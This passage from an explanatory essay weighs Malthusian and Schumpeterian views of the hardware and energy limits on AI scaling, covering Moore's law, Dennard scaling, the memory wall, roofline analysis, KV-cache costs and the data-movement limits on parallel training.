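# Malthusian and Schumpeterian views of the hardware and energy limits on scaling AI

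## What do the two views claim?

For more than a decade, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems largely by using far more computation for each generation than for the last. Researchers disagree about whether this can continue. On the Malthusian view, demand for computation is growing faster than the physical means of supplying it, so growth must soon slow. On the Schumpeterian view, a new way of building computers will displace the present one and restart growth. The views are named after the economists Thomas Malthus and Joseph Schumpeter.

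### Compute, and why AI needs so much of it

A chatbot runs on a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers (parameters) and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. To train the network, a developer feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Running the trained network to answer a request is called inference.

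Training and running an AI system both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and compute is the total number of FLOP required. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip is. For language models, the usual approximation is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but a popular system produces tokens for millions of people, so the total can still be large.

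AI models have become more capable in a fairly regular way as compute has increased. According to scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used to train it, provided the model and its training data grow too. If the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, then ten times the compute cuts that part by 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by another 11%. Steady improvement by this route therefore needs exponential growth in compute, which is why a limit on supply would matter so much. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, cite an example in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, and a trillion-dollar model would get just over 91%. Better training methods have since changed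 those percentages, but diminishing returns of this kind are typical.

Developers have so far kept increasing the compute they use to train AI. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that training compute doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010, and every six months between 2010 and 2022 (every ten months for the largest models from 2015 on). The research institute Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects slower growth in compute to slow AI progress, because compute correlates strongly with capability. But algorithms and data improved over the same years, so compute may not explain all of the gain in capability. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms by multiplying compute by the gain from them. If compute grows fourfold in a year and new algorithms get three times as much out of each FLOP, effective compute grows twelvefold.

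### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the von Neumann design

Computation became cheap because transistors became cheap. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to get the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the packaging cost over more of them, but beyond some number too many chips come out defective. The best number in 1965 was about 50. Moore saw it doubling every year and projected 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, he revised the doubling time to two years in 1975. Moore's law is an observation about manufacturing economics, and no law of physics guarantees it. AI has depended on it heavily. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* puts the doubling time of FLOP/s in GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at roughly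 two years, mainly because of smaller transistors and more processing cores per chip.

Moore also asked whether a crowded chip would overheat, and answered that shrinking the components would allow higher speed for the same power per unit area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor, and the resulting rule is now named after Dennard. A transistor uses power of roughly C × V² × f, where C is now its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V its voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. If every dimension and the voltage are reduced by a factor k, capacitance falls by k and V² by k², while the transistor can switch k times faster, so its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so a chip of the same area can hold k² times as many of these faster transistors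 without giving off more heat.

Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s because voltage stopped falling. Transistors with very low threshold voltages leak current even when they are off, and as the chip company Rambus explains, without lower voltages designers cannot hold power constant and also get the full performance gain. If V stays fixed in the formula while everything else keeps scaling, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the larger one did, on 1/k² of the area. With k = 1.4, heat per unit area doubles each generation. Designers responded by holding clock speeds down and putting more processors side by side.

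Moore's law concerns how many components fit on a chip at the lowest cost, and Dennard scaling concerns the power they use, though people often confuse the two. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) treats low heat as a precondition for adding transistors decade after decade. That seems right for the early decades, but component counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, even though shrinking the components no longer kept power use in check. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that American industry had assumed it could always get more compute for a tolerable amount of energy.

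In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer with one unit for arithmetic, another for control, and a separate memory holding both the data and the program. According to an account hosted by Carleton College, his was the first widely circulated document on the stored-program computer, and later designers used it as a primer. Nearly every computer since has kept memory separate from the processor. This makes the machine easy to reprogram, but numbers must travel from memory to the processor before it can use them. As early as 1965, Moore suggested in his article that designers might instead distribute memory throughout the machine.

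"Hardware paradigm" here means a way of building computers with one physical basis and organisation. The current paradigm is digital silicon chips with memory separate from the processor, built using CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all such chips.

### The Malthusian argument

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, while food grows at best arithmetically, by a constant amount. He took 25 years as the doubling time for population and allowed food to rise by its original quantity every 25 years. At those rates, after 225 years population would have grown from 1 to 512 and food from 1 to 10. People cannot live without food, so either fewer births or earlier deaths must hold their numbers down to the supply.

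For AI hardware the argument runs:

1. To keep improving AI at the recent pace, developers need compute to multiply by a large factor every year.
2. Compute needs several physical inputs at once, among them chips, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between memory and processor) and electricity, and a shortage of any one holds back the whole.
3. At least one of these inputs grows more slowly than demand, and nobody can speed it up much within a few years.
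4. Developers have covered the gap so far from reserves, such as investors' money and spare generating capacity, and the reserves are finite.
5. Therefore growth in compute must soon fall towards the growth rate of the scarcest input, and AI progress will slow with it unless algorithms make up the difference.

The Malthusian argument works even if an input grows exponentially rather than arithmetically, as long as it grows more slowly than demand. A calculator for a course at Stanford University uses default growth rates of 310% a year for compute demand, 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity. After three years, demand has grown 69-fold, chip production has tripled and energy capacity has risen by half. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the bandwidth figure describes successive generations of chip while the production figure describes the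 whole industry's output. Consumption also cannot outgrow production like this for long, because computation is limited by the chips available. The figures are therefore better read as an illustration of the mismatch than as a forecast.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by drawing on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled world population and industry together. In their model, a feedback loop drives AI's growth until it nears a carrying capacity and levels off. They warn that industry's attempts to push past the limits could end in "overshoot and collapse", which is a further claim because the premises above imply only a slowdown.

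Malthus's forecast was wrong, which is a reason to doubt the analogy between his argument and the limits on AI. The Critical Post's *Planet-Wide Bottlenecks*, an essay that applies his argument to AI's demand for power and chips, acknowledges that farm productivity rose, trade expanded and fertility fell in many societies. His premise about food was the one that failed, and the equivalent premise for AI is that nobody can speed up the supply of the scarce input. The essay argues in defence that relieving one bottleneck exposes another, so chips may become the limit once there is enough electricity, and then memory once there are enough chips.

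### The Schumpeterian argument

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, Schumpeter dismissed Malthus's law of population as a "bogey". Schumpeter's own theory starts from the idea that capitalism is always changing. In the chapter on creative destruction (1950 edition), he argues that price competition between similar firms matters little beside competition from a new product, technology or form of organisation, which strikes existing firms "at their foundations and their very lives". For example, a department store or mail-order house threatens a neighbourhood shop far more than another shop of the same type does.

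Schumpeter also argued that nobody can know whether the great inventions are over. A surveyor can rank plots of land by fertility and assume that farmers took the best ones first, leaving only poorer land, but nobody can rank technologies that haven't been invented. "Technological possibilities are an uncharted sea", he wrote, and the ones still to come may be more or less productive than any so far.

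Applied to AI hardware:

1. The limits now in sight belong to the present hardware paradigm, and computation in general could go much further.
2. As those limits bind, a machine that avoids them becomes very valuable, which draws in money and inventors.
3. At least one such machine can be developed, manufactured in quantity and programmed for useful AI work.
4. Therefore a new hardware paradigm will displace the present one and growth in compute will restart.

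Schumpeter's own writing supports less of this view than its name suggests. In his account, the impulse for change comes from the new goods and methods that enterprise creates, whether or not anything has run short. The idea that scarcity brings about the replacement is not his. He called his argument a "negative result", meaning that there is no reason to expect exhaustion, and wrote that we cannot assert that vanished opportunities will be replaced by others at least as large. He also thought we should judge the process over decades or centuries, which makes his account hard to use for forecasting the next five years.

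In *To Infinity and Beyond!* (2026), Naudé criticizes the broader tradition of growth theory built on creative destruction, mainly for neglecting energy and for assuming that one input can always substitute for another. He is writing about the whole economy, but the objection also applies to AI hardware. A new kind of chip might work without fast external memory, but it would still need electricity, though perhaps less than current chips do.

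The Malthusian and Schumpeterian conclusions could both be right, since compute growth could slow in a few years and restart in twenty. Most of the practical disagreement is about timing, including whether the replacement technology arrives before the shortage or long after it.

Both labels are shorthand, and most participants do not apply them to themselves. The computer scientists Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu, for instance, disagree about how much improvement is left in current chips. Where the words do appear, they often mean something else. *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?*, in American Affairs, is about whether AI itself will be the new technology that revives the economy. Many people hold parts of both views. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) includes both "Every technology hits a wall" and "Constraints don't end progress."

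### Three kinds of limit

Arguments about "the limits of computing" often go wrong because people mean different things by a limit.

A law of physics holds for any machine that meets its conditions. Under the Landauer limit, for example, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, however good the engineering. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that such limits are very unlikely to block an AI-driven boom this century, because they leave room for three to four orders of magnitude more workers even at today's energy use per head. Naudé points out that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would, within 400 years, produce enough waste heat to boil the Earth's surface. That is growth by a factor of about 9,000, so the two sources roughly agree on how much growth is possible but differ on the century in which the limits become a concern.

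A limit of present engineering applies only to one way of building things. The voltage floor that ended Dennard scaling, for example, comes from how silicon transistors leak. Such limits can be very far from the physical ones. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could raise effective compute about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in total if it approached the Landauer limit. If that is even roughly right, people who disagree about whether chips are near their limit may both be correct, because they may mean different limits. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) makes hardware progress slow as efficiency approaches a ceiling, but users can set that ceiling themselves, and whether they choose a hundredfold or a millionfold greatly affects the result.

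The limit closest to Malthus's is one on pace, where supply grows too slowly. The world has plenty of energy and silicon, but power plants, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, and investors want evidence before they commit. Epoch AI notes that the second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster built by the AI company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times more. That would be about $10 trillion, and nobody can predict the returns. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists two such problems among the main obstacles to further scaling. Scaling may stop being profitable, or production may not expand fast enough.

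### Two kinds of relief

Incumbents can keep improving what they already make. Rambus quotes Mark Bohr of Intel, who conceded that Dennard's simple rules no longer sufficed and listed the industry's responses, including strained silicon, metal gates and multi-gate transistors. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) describes decades of hardware progress as incremental improvement within one paradigm of smaller transistors and more of them working in parallel.

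Alternatively, a new paradigm could replace the old one. Only this is Schumpeterian in the strict sense, and it depends on whether the technology changes, regardless of who sells it. GPUs that beat older processors at AI work don't qualify, even if they hurt the makers of those processors, because they are still digital CMOS chips with separate memory. An established firm could also introduce a new paradigm. The threat of replacement may itself produce steady improvement, since Schumpeter held that this sort of competition "disciplines before it attacks".

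| | Steady improvement by incumbents | Replacement by a new paradigm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law of physics | Can approach it | Can avoid it only by not meeting its conditions (a computer that erases no bits escapes the Landauer limit) |
| Limit of present engineering | Can postpone it with new materials or layouts | Can remove it, and brings engineering limits of its own |
| Supply that grows too slowly | Can build more, and get more compute from each watt | Can turn to a less scarce input, after building factories for the new machine |

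Better algorithms, including the paradigm shifts that *From AGI to ASI* discusses, can also keep AI progress going. They raise effective compute without new hardware, so progress that comes from them would not confirm the Schumpeterian view.

A new paradigm also starts at a disadvantage because researchers choose methods that suit the machines they have. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recommends writing algorithms for new platforms before those platforms are widely available, partly to create a market for them. Unknown limits are harder to address. Engineers know the limits of silicon well after decades of running into them, but Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, warns that the difficulties of emerging technologies may point to limits nobody has yet identified.

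## Why does moving data limit AI chips?

An AI processor can multiply numbers much faster than its memory can supply them, and fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. Calculation has sped up more quickly than memory, and computer architects call the widening gap the memory wall. In *AI is hitting a wall*, Roy calls breaking it essential for AI to keep spreading without an equal rise in energy use and hardware. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Generating text for one person can leave more than 99% of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, while training the same model can use most of it.

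### The memory hierarchy

A chip can't keep everything close to its arithmetic circuits, so designers give it several layers of memory, from small and fast to large and slow. On the A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, registers hold the numbers in use. Each of the chip's 108 processing units has up to 164 kilobytes of shared memory, and all of them use a common 40-megabyte cache. These layers are SRAM, which stores each bit in a few transistors on the processor itself. Everything else goes into HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and fits far more bits into the same area than SRAM, but manufacturers make it by a different process, on separate chips.

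*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the bandwidth of the A100's shared memory at about 19 terabytes a second (TB/s), the common cache at 5 and HBM at 2. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured delays on three NVIDIA GPUs of about 30 clock cycles to get a number from shared memory and more than 550 from main memory. The A100's on-chip memory totals less than 100 megabytes. A large language model's parameters take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so they must be stored in HBM, and the chip must fetch them each time it needs them.

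Energy use differs even more. The table below gives figures for two chip generations, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The 45-nanometre (nm) figures come from a table by the engineer Mark Horowitz, which John Hennessy of Stanford reproduces in slides from January 2026. The figures for the much later 7 nm generation come from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). The cache, HBM and DRAM entries are for fetching 64 bits.

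| | 45 nm | 7 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit multiplication | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Register access | 6 | |
| Small on-chip memory | 10 | 7.5 |
| Larger on-chip caches | 20–100 | |
| HBM (second generation) | | 350 |
| Ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 |

In the 45 nm column, a trip to DRAM uses 1,200 to 2,400 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. Each trip brings back four 16-bit numbers, so fetching one number uses about 300 to 600 times as much energy as a multiplication. With HBM and the newer multiplier, the ratio per number is still about 400.

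### Why distance costs energy

To send a bit down a wire, a circuit has to charge or discharge the whole wire. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives the energy this takes as ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the change in voltage. Capacitance is proportional to length, so the energy is too, and long wires also need repeaters, which use additional energy. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) assumes 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre for the wiring inside a memory chip. At that rate, moving a 16-bit number one millimetre takes 3.2 pJ, about fifteen times the energy of multiplying it on a 7 nm chip.

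Larger memories take more energy to read for the same reason. A memory is a grid of cells, and reading one cell requires driving wires that run across the grid, so more cells mean longer wires. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that fetching a 16-bit word at 45 nm takes 0.12 pJ from a file of 16 registers, 11 pJ from an SRAM of about 32,000 words and 640 pJ from DRAM.

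Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy of moving data, because they don't shorten the wires to memory. Between 45 nm and 7 nm, the energy of a 32-bit multiplication fell by almost two-thirds, while that of an ordinary DRAM access stayed at 1,300 pJ. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, cites a Google analysis showing that SRAM access improved only 1.3 to 2.4 times over the same generations. DRAM access improved 6.3 times, but through packaging, because HBM placed the memory closer to the processor.

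Even so, HBM uses a lot of power. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a program that read memory as fast as possible on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs. On each GPU, the memory drew 248 watts, about 35% of the power budget, while delivering 4.52 TB/s, or 6.9 pJ per bit. Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 pJ per bit for the same generation of memory (HBM3E), and attribute 74% of HBM's energy in such work to moving data inside the stack. The higher figure is probably the better guide to energy use in operation, since it comes from GPUs under load and includes standby power.

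The newest generation, HBM4, may not change this much. Olgun and colleagues' model predicts that it will use at most 6% less energy per bit than HBM3E when each runs at full speed, so more bandwidth will still require more power. At 3 to 7 pJ per bit, a chip that reads 20 TB/s would use roughly 500 to 1,100 watts for memory alone.

Lee and Bruck conclude that physics may cap the growth of AI unless computation moves closer to its data. They base this on their estimate that one memory access in a modern system uses 200 to 1,000 times as much energy as one operation. This ratio overstates the problem when a chip can use a number many times after fetching it. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) pass numbers through a grid of multipliers, which reuses each fetched value more than 100 times, according to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*. How much data movement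 limits a chip therefore depends on how much arithmetic the task allows for each byte moved.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves from memory. Suppose a task needs W operations and moves Q bytes, on a chip with a peak rate of P FLOP/s and a bandwidth of B bytes a second. The arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B. A good program does both at once, so the task takes at least the longer of the two times. Dividing W by that time gives an upper bound on speed:

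attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I, where I = W/Q is the arithmetic intensity

The roofline model is named for the shape of the bound when plotted against intensity, which rises and then goes flat. The corner is at I = P/B. Tasks to the left of the corner are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed them up, and tasks to the right are compute-bound. For 16-bit numbers, the corner is at 156 FLOP per byte on the A100. It is at about 295 on the A100's successor, the H100, according to *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* by the AI-serving company Baseten.

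Whether a task reaches the corner depends on its mathematics. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of the dot product, in which a chip multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. With 16-bit numbers, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every four bytes, an intensity of 0.5. Multiplying two large n × n matrices has a much higher intensity, because each matrix has n² numbers but the product needs about 2n³ operations. If the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, it moves 6n² bytes, and the intensity is n/3. For n = 4,096 that is about 1,365, far above the corner on either chip.

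### One user on one chip

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, they fill 70 gigabytes (GB), and a single H100 serving one user must read them all to produce each token. At the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, this takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 48 tokens a second.

Each token takes 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion FLOP. The H100's peak at 8 bits is about 2,000 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second), so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds and would allow about 14,000 tokens a second if nothing else limited the speed. But the chip does only 2 FLOP for each byte it moves, and it would need to do about 600 to reach its peak (the corner of the roofline for 8-bit numbers). The arithmetic circuits therefore work about 0.3% of the time.

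Reading the data also takes far more energy than the arithmetic. At 6.9 pJ per bit, reading 70 GB takes 3.9 joules. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 pJ per FLOP on an H100 kept busy with large matrices, and at that rate the arithmetic would need 0.14 joules.

Real systems often don't reach the bandwidth limit either. When Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s with a batch of 32 requests, it used only 32% of peak bandwidth while generating text. Each small calculation has a start-up delay, and splitting the model across chips leaves each one with pieces too small to stream at full speed. So part of the shortfall people blame on the memory wall is inefficiency, and better engineering might double or triple the bandwidth that systems get from their existing memory.

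### Batching and the KV cache

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. If the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to a whole batch of users, the intensity becomes 2 × the number of users and reaches the corner at about 300 users. Each user still gets 48 tokens a second, but the chip produces about 14,000 in total. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* derives the threshold in the same way for an older Google chip, the TPU v5e, and gets 240.

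Unfortunately the users don't share everything. To generate a token, a language model compares it with every earlier token in the conversation, a step called attention. Recomputing what it needs to know about those tokens every time would be wasteful, so the model stores two lists of numbers for each of them in each layer, a key and a value. This store is the KV cache, and its size per token is:

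2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

LLaMA 3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (parts of the attention step that work side by side) and 128 numbers per head, according to How To Scale Your Model. With 8-bit numbers, its cache takes 164 kilobytes per token, so a user with 8,192 tokens of context needs 1.34 GB. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the model's parameters take up 70 GB of it. That leaves room for seven such users, while the caches for 300 would take 400 GB.

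More memory wouldn't be enough, because the chip also has to read every user's cache for every token. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that all users in a batch share one read of the parameters, but each user adds another cache to read. With 300 users on an H100 with unlimited memory, each step would have to read 70 GB of parameters and 403 GB of caches, which would take 141 milliseconds. The chip would produce about 2,100 tokens a second in total, or 15% of what its arithmetic speed allows. Adding more users would raise the total only slowly, towards a ceiling of about 2,500.

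How To Scale Your Model shows the same effect for LLaMA 2-13B, an older model with a large cache, on eight TPU v5e chips. In theory, going from 1 user to 240 raises output from 201 to 964 tokens a second, less than fivefold, but the chips run out of memory at around 16 users.

### The same example on newer chips

Hennessy's Stanford slides list the TPU v7, a recent Google chip, with 2,300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 192 GB of memory and 7.37 TB/s of bandwidth. The comparison below uses the same 70-billion-parameter model and assumes that the chip's 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, as on the H100.

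| | H100 | TPU v7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens a second for one user | 48 | 105 |
| Tokens a second if only arithmetic mattered | 14,000 | 33,000 |
| Users needed to balance the two, ignoring caches | 300 | 310 |
| Users with 8,192 tokens of context that fit in memory | 7 | 90 |
| Total tokens a second with that many users | 300 | 3,500 |

The newer chip is about twice as fast for one user, and the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth has barely moved. The larger gain is in total output, where it does more than ten times as well because it has room for more caches. It still reaches only 11% of its arithmetic limit. MatX (2025), a chip start-up, gives a similar figure of about 10% for inference with current models, against about 70% in training, and blames the time spent loading KV caches. (MatX sells chips meant to fix this.)

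NVIDIA's 2026 generation, Rubin, has 288 GB of memory and reads about 20 TB/s, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on a personal website. It could generate about 286 tokens a second for our one user, six times as many as the H100. According to the same notes, Rubin takes about 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and this time has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of HBM. Designers have added capacity about as fast as bandwidth, and providers fill that capacity with larger models and more users, so each user may see little improvement in speed.

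### How fast the gap has grown

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "memory wall" to William Wulf and Sally McKee in 1995, well before modern AI. Wulf and McKee imagined a processor that finds 80% of its data in fast cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If it performs one operation per clock cycle, memory limits its speed once a DRAM fetch takes more than five cycles. They observed that processors and memory were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them would also grow exponentially. This is the Malthusian argument about compute, applied to the parts of a single computer.

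Gholami and colleagues found that the peak FLOP/s of server hardware had grown threefold every two years over the previous two decades, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. Part of the growth in FLOP/s came from a switch to lower-precision arithmetic, which also reduces the amount of data that memory has to deliver, so a comparison at fixed precision is fairer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's 64-bit FLOP/s rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 and its bandwidth 17-fold. The gap therefore widened nearly fivefold, compared with more than twentyfold over ten years at the rates Gholami and colleagues found.

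Google's chips show a similar trend at 16 bits. From the TPU v2 to the TPU v7, peak FLOP/s grew 50-fold and bandwidth 12-fold, which moved the corner of the roofline from 77 to 312 FLOP per byte. Most of that shift came before the v4. Between the v4 and the v7, arithmetic grew about eightfold and bandwidth sixfold. Rubin's 20 TB/s is six times the H100's bandwidth after four years, or about 2.4-fold every two years, well above the historical rate. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is still growing, but it has grown more slowly on these chips recently, now that manufacturers have more reason to spend money on memory.

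Bandwidth lags partly because the connections to HBM leave the processor along its edge, while arithmetic circuits fill its area. Doubling the sides of a chip gives four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the edge for connections. Manufacturers have got around this by fitting more stacks and more wires per stack. According to Ma and Patterson, the H100 has five stacks that can each deliver up to 819 GB/s, and Rubin has eight, each with twice as many pins, that can each deliver about 2,000 GB/s.

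Ma and Patterson find that HBM became 1.35 times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. By the same measures, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. But Lemieux and Overton report that the price of DDR5, a newer kind of ordinary memory, rose fivefold from September 2025 to August 2026 as factories switched to the more profitable HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that shortages of HBM and of the capacity to package it have repeatedly held back the production of AI chips. This fits the Malthusian view better than the energy figures do, because supply has not expanded as fast as demand.

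### Why generating text suffers more than training

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at the same time. Each parameter it fetches is used in thousands of multiplications, which puts the intensity far above the corner. The same is true of prefill, the step in which a model processes a user's prompt, and any prompt longer than a few hundred tokens makes that step compute-bound. Training has a separate data-movement problem in the links between chips.

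Generation (decode) works one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. In the experiment by Adiletta and colleagues, the H100s used 90% of their power budget while reading prompts and 34% while generating. Gholami and colleagues found that on an ordinary Intel processor, GPT-2, which generates word by word, took much longer than BERT-Base, which reads its whole input at once, even though the two models needed about the same number of operations.

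Reasoning models make the memory bottleneck worse because they generate a long series of intermediate thoughts before they answer. At 48 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of thought take three and a half minutes, while the arithmetic alone would take less than a second. The cache also grows with every token. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which involves generating many long answers, so that part of training becomes memory-bound too.

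An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, calling tools and reading the results. Lemieux and Overton note that agents use a model far more often than a person does. Agents also build up long contexts. With 100,000 tokens of context, each user of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 16.4 GB of cache. The TPU v7 could hold caches for seven such users, and its total output would fall from 3,500 tokens a second to about 280.

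Agents have two advantages. Much of their input is documents and tool results, which they can read in parallel like a prompt. And when nobody is waiting for an answer, a provider can run slow, large batches if it has enough memory for the caches.

### How software reduces the traffic

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and uses only a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the number of bytes the chip must read to serve one user. But in a large batch, different users need different experts, so the chip reads nearly all of them. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, each expert serves about an eighth of the batch, so the provider needs about 2,400 users instead of 300 to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

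Ma and Patterson conclude that sparse models make inference harder because they need more memory and communication, while *Entries for July 14, 2026* treats sparsity as improving performance with almost no drawback. Both views can be right, depending on who serves the model. *Entries* estimates that a rack of Rubin chips running a sparse model would ideally use a batch of about 2,000 and would produce 128,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini models. A large provider can easily fill such a batch, but a hospital running a private copy probably can't.

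Compressing the KV cache helps more directly. In LLaMA 3-70B, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. If every query head had its own keys and values, as in older designs, the cache would be eight times as large, and the H100 would not have room for even one user with 8,192 tokens. In the LLaMA 2-13B example, How To Scale Your Model finds that a cache one-fifth the size raises the theoretical output at 240 users from 964 to 4,529 tokens a second. Developers can also store each cached value in fewer bits. But the compressed cache still grows with context length, so users who ask for longer contexts can use up the saving.

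Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token each time it reads its parameters. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. If three tokens per pass survive on average, the speed rises from 48 tokens a second to almost 150, before counting the time the small model takes. The checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A large batch leaves little capacity idle, which is why Adiletta and colleagues describe the method as effective only for small batches. A provider therefore can't get the full gains from batching and speculative decoding at the same time.

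A more radical option is to replace word-by-word generation with diffusion models, which produce a whole passage at once and then refine it over several rounds. Ma and Patterson say diffusion is the only current trend that mainly needs more compute, which they consider relatively easy to supply.

Providers can also use more chips. Eight H100s have a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, enough in principle to generate 383 tokens a second for our one user. But the chips would have to exchange results at every layer, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of text generation, lists the resulting synchronisation delays among the main bottlenecks, along with bandwidth, memory capacity and compute. Most of the chips' combined 640 GB of memory would also sit empty, so the provider would be paying for unused capacity to get bandwidth. As long as there is HBM to buy, the memory wall affects the price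 and speed of each token more than it limits how many tokens the world can generate.

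## How large can one training run become?

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that a single training run could grow about 40-fold beyond the largest known one before traffic between chips seriously reduces their output, and about 40,000-fold before network delays make further growth impossible. Both estimates depend heavily on an assumption about how many tokens a model can usefully process at once, and later measurements suggest that the 40-fold figure may be more than a hundred times too low. Developers may well run short of money, or of chips in one place, before they reach either threshold.

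### Four ways to split a run

In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, compute the gradient (how to change each parameter to reduce the error) and update the parameters. The next step starts from the updated parameters, so the steps must happen in order. Within a step, developers can divide the work among the chips in four ways, and large runs combine several of them.

| | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | How often |
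| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | A gradient for every parameter | Once a step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) | Whenever a token leaves its layers, forwards or backwards |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results, which the chips add together | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
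| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Activations of tokens that need another chip's expert | In every layer |

The developers of Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, trained it on 4,096 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, they used 64 copies of the model, divided each copy into 8 pipeline stages, and split each stage across 8 chips. Given Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for layer width and batch size (about 4 million tokens), each chip would receive about 5.5 billion numbers per step for data parallelism. Tensor parallelism would add about 2.8 billion for each of the several layers a chip works on. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within small groups of chips connected by very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and use the slower network between groups for the rest.

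Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle. The last stage sits idle until the first tokens reach it, so developers split the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 microbatches. Better schedules can remove this idle time. But smaller microbatches give each chip less arithmetic to do each time it fetches its parameters, so memory bandwidth again becomes a constraint.

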